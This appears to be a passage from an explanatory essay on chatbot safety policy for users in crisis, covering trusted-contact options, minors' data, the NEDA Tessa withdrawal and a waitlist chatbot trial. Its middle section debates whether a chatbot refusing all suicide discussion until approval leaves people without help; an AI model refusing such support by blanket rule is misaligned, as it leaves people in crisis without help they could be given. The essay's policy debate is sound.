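Companies have options between calling the police and doing nothing. Software can switch a conversation to a safer model without anyone reading it. OpenAI was considering letting users agree in advance to have ChatGPT contact someone they trust in a severe case. This respects the user's choice, although people who are hiding a crisis may be the least likely to sign up. Companies could reserve human review for accounts with repeated, high-confidence flags, which would expose far fewer conversations than reviewing every one.

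The conflict is sharper for children. The states suing OpenAI accuse it of both failing to protect minors and collecting their data without proper consent. To protect minors better, a company has to work out which users are minors, and that usually means collecting or inferring more about its users.

### Whether a strict gate leaves people without help

Many people talk to a chatbot because no person is available, so a rule that makes it refuse to discuss suicide until someone approves it could leave them alone in a crisis. OpenAI's estimates lend this objection some support, because even if they are several times too high, a blanket refusal would affect a very large number of conversations every week. The Raines' lawyers, however, describe the old refusal rule as a clear boundary that protected users from growing dependent on ChatGPT. Neither side's documents include a comparison of what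 happened to people who got a refusal and people who got a supportive reply.

Tessa shows that a chatbot doesn't always add to the help available. Tens of thousands of people a year had used NEDA's helpline. The charity closed it while promoting the chatbot, then had to withdraw the chatbot too. NEDA still offered a screening tool and other resources, but callers could no longer talk to a volunteer. This loss came from replacing a human service with software that NEDA hadn't checked after it changed, not from the strict approval that critics fear will leave people with no help.

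Testing a chatbot can also give people access to it. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* reports a randomised trial of a scripted chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Health professionals and people who had recovered from eating disorders helped design its 30-minute session. A similar trial of a generative chatbot, with clinicians on call, could help some people on a waiting list while showing whether the chatbot is safe enough to offer more widely.

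A prior-approval requirement could also apply only to products offered as therapy or crisis support. Other agents would not need approval to give a hotline number and pass the user to a person. That response would be enough for the woman cancelling her appointments, and OpenAI's experience suggests that safeguards work best in short exchanges like hers.
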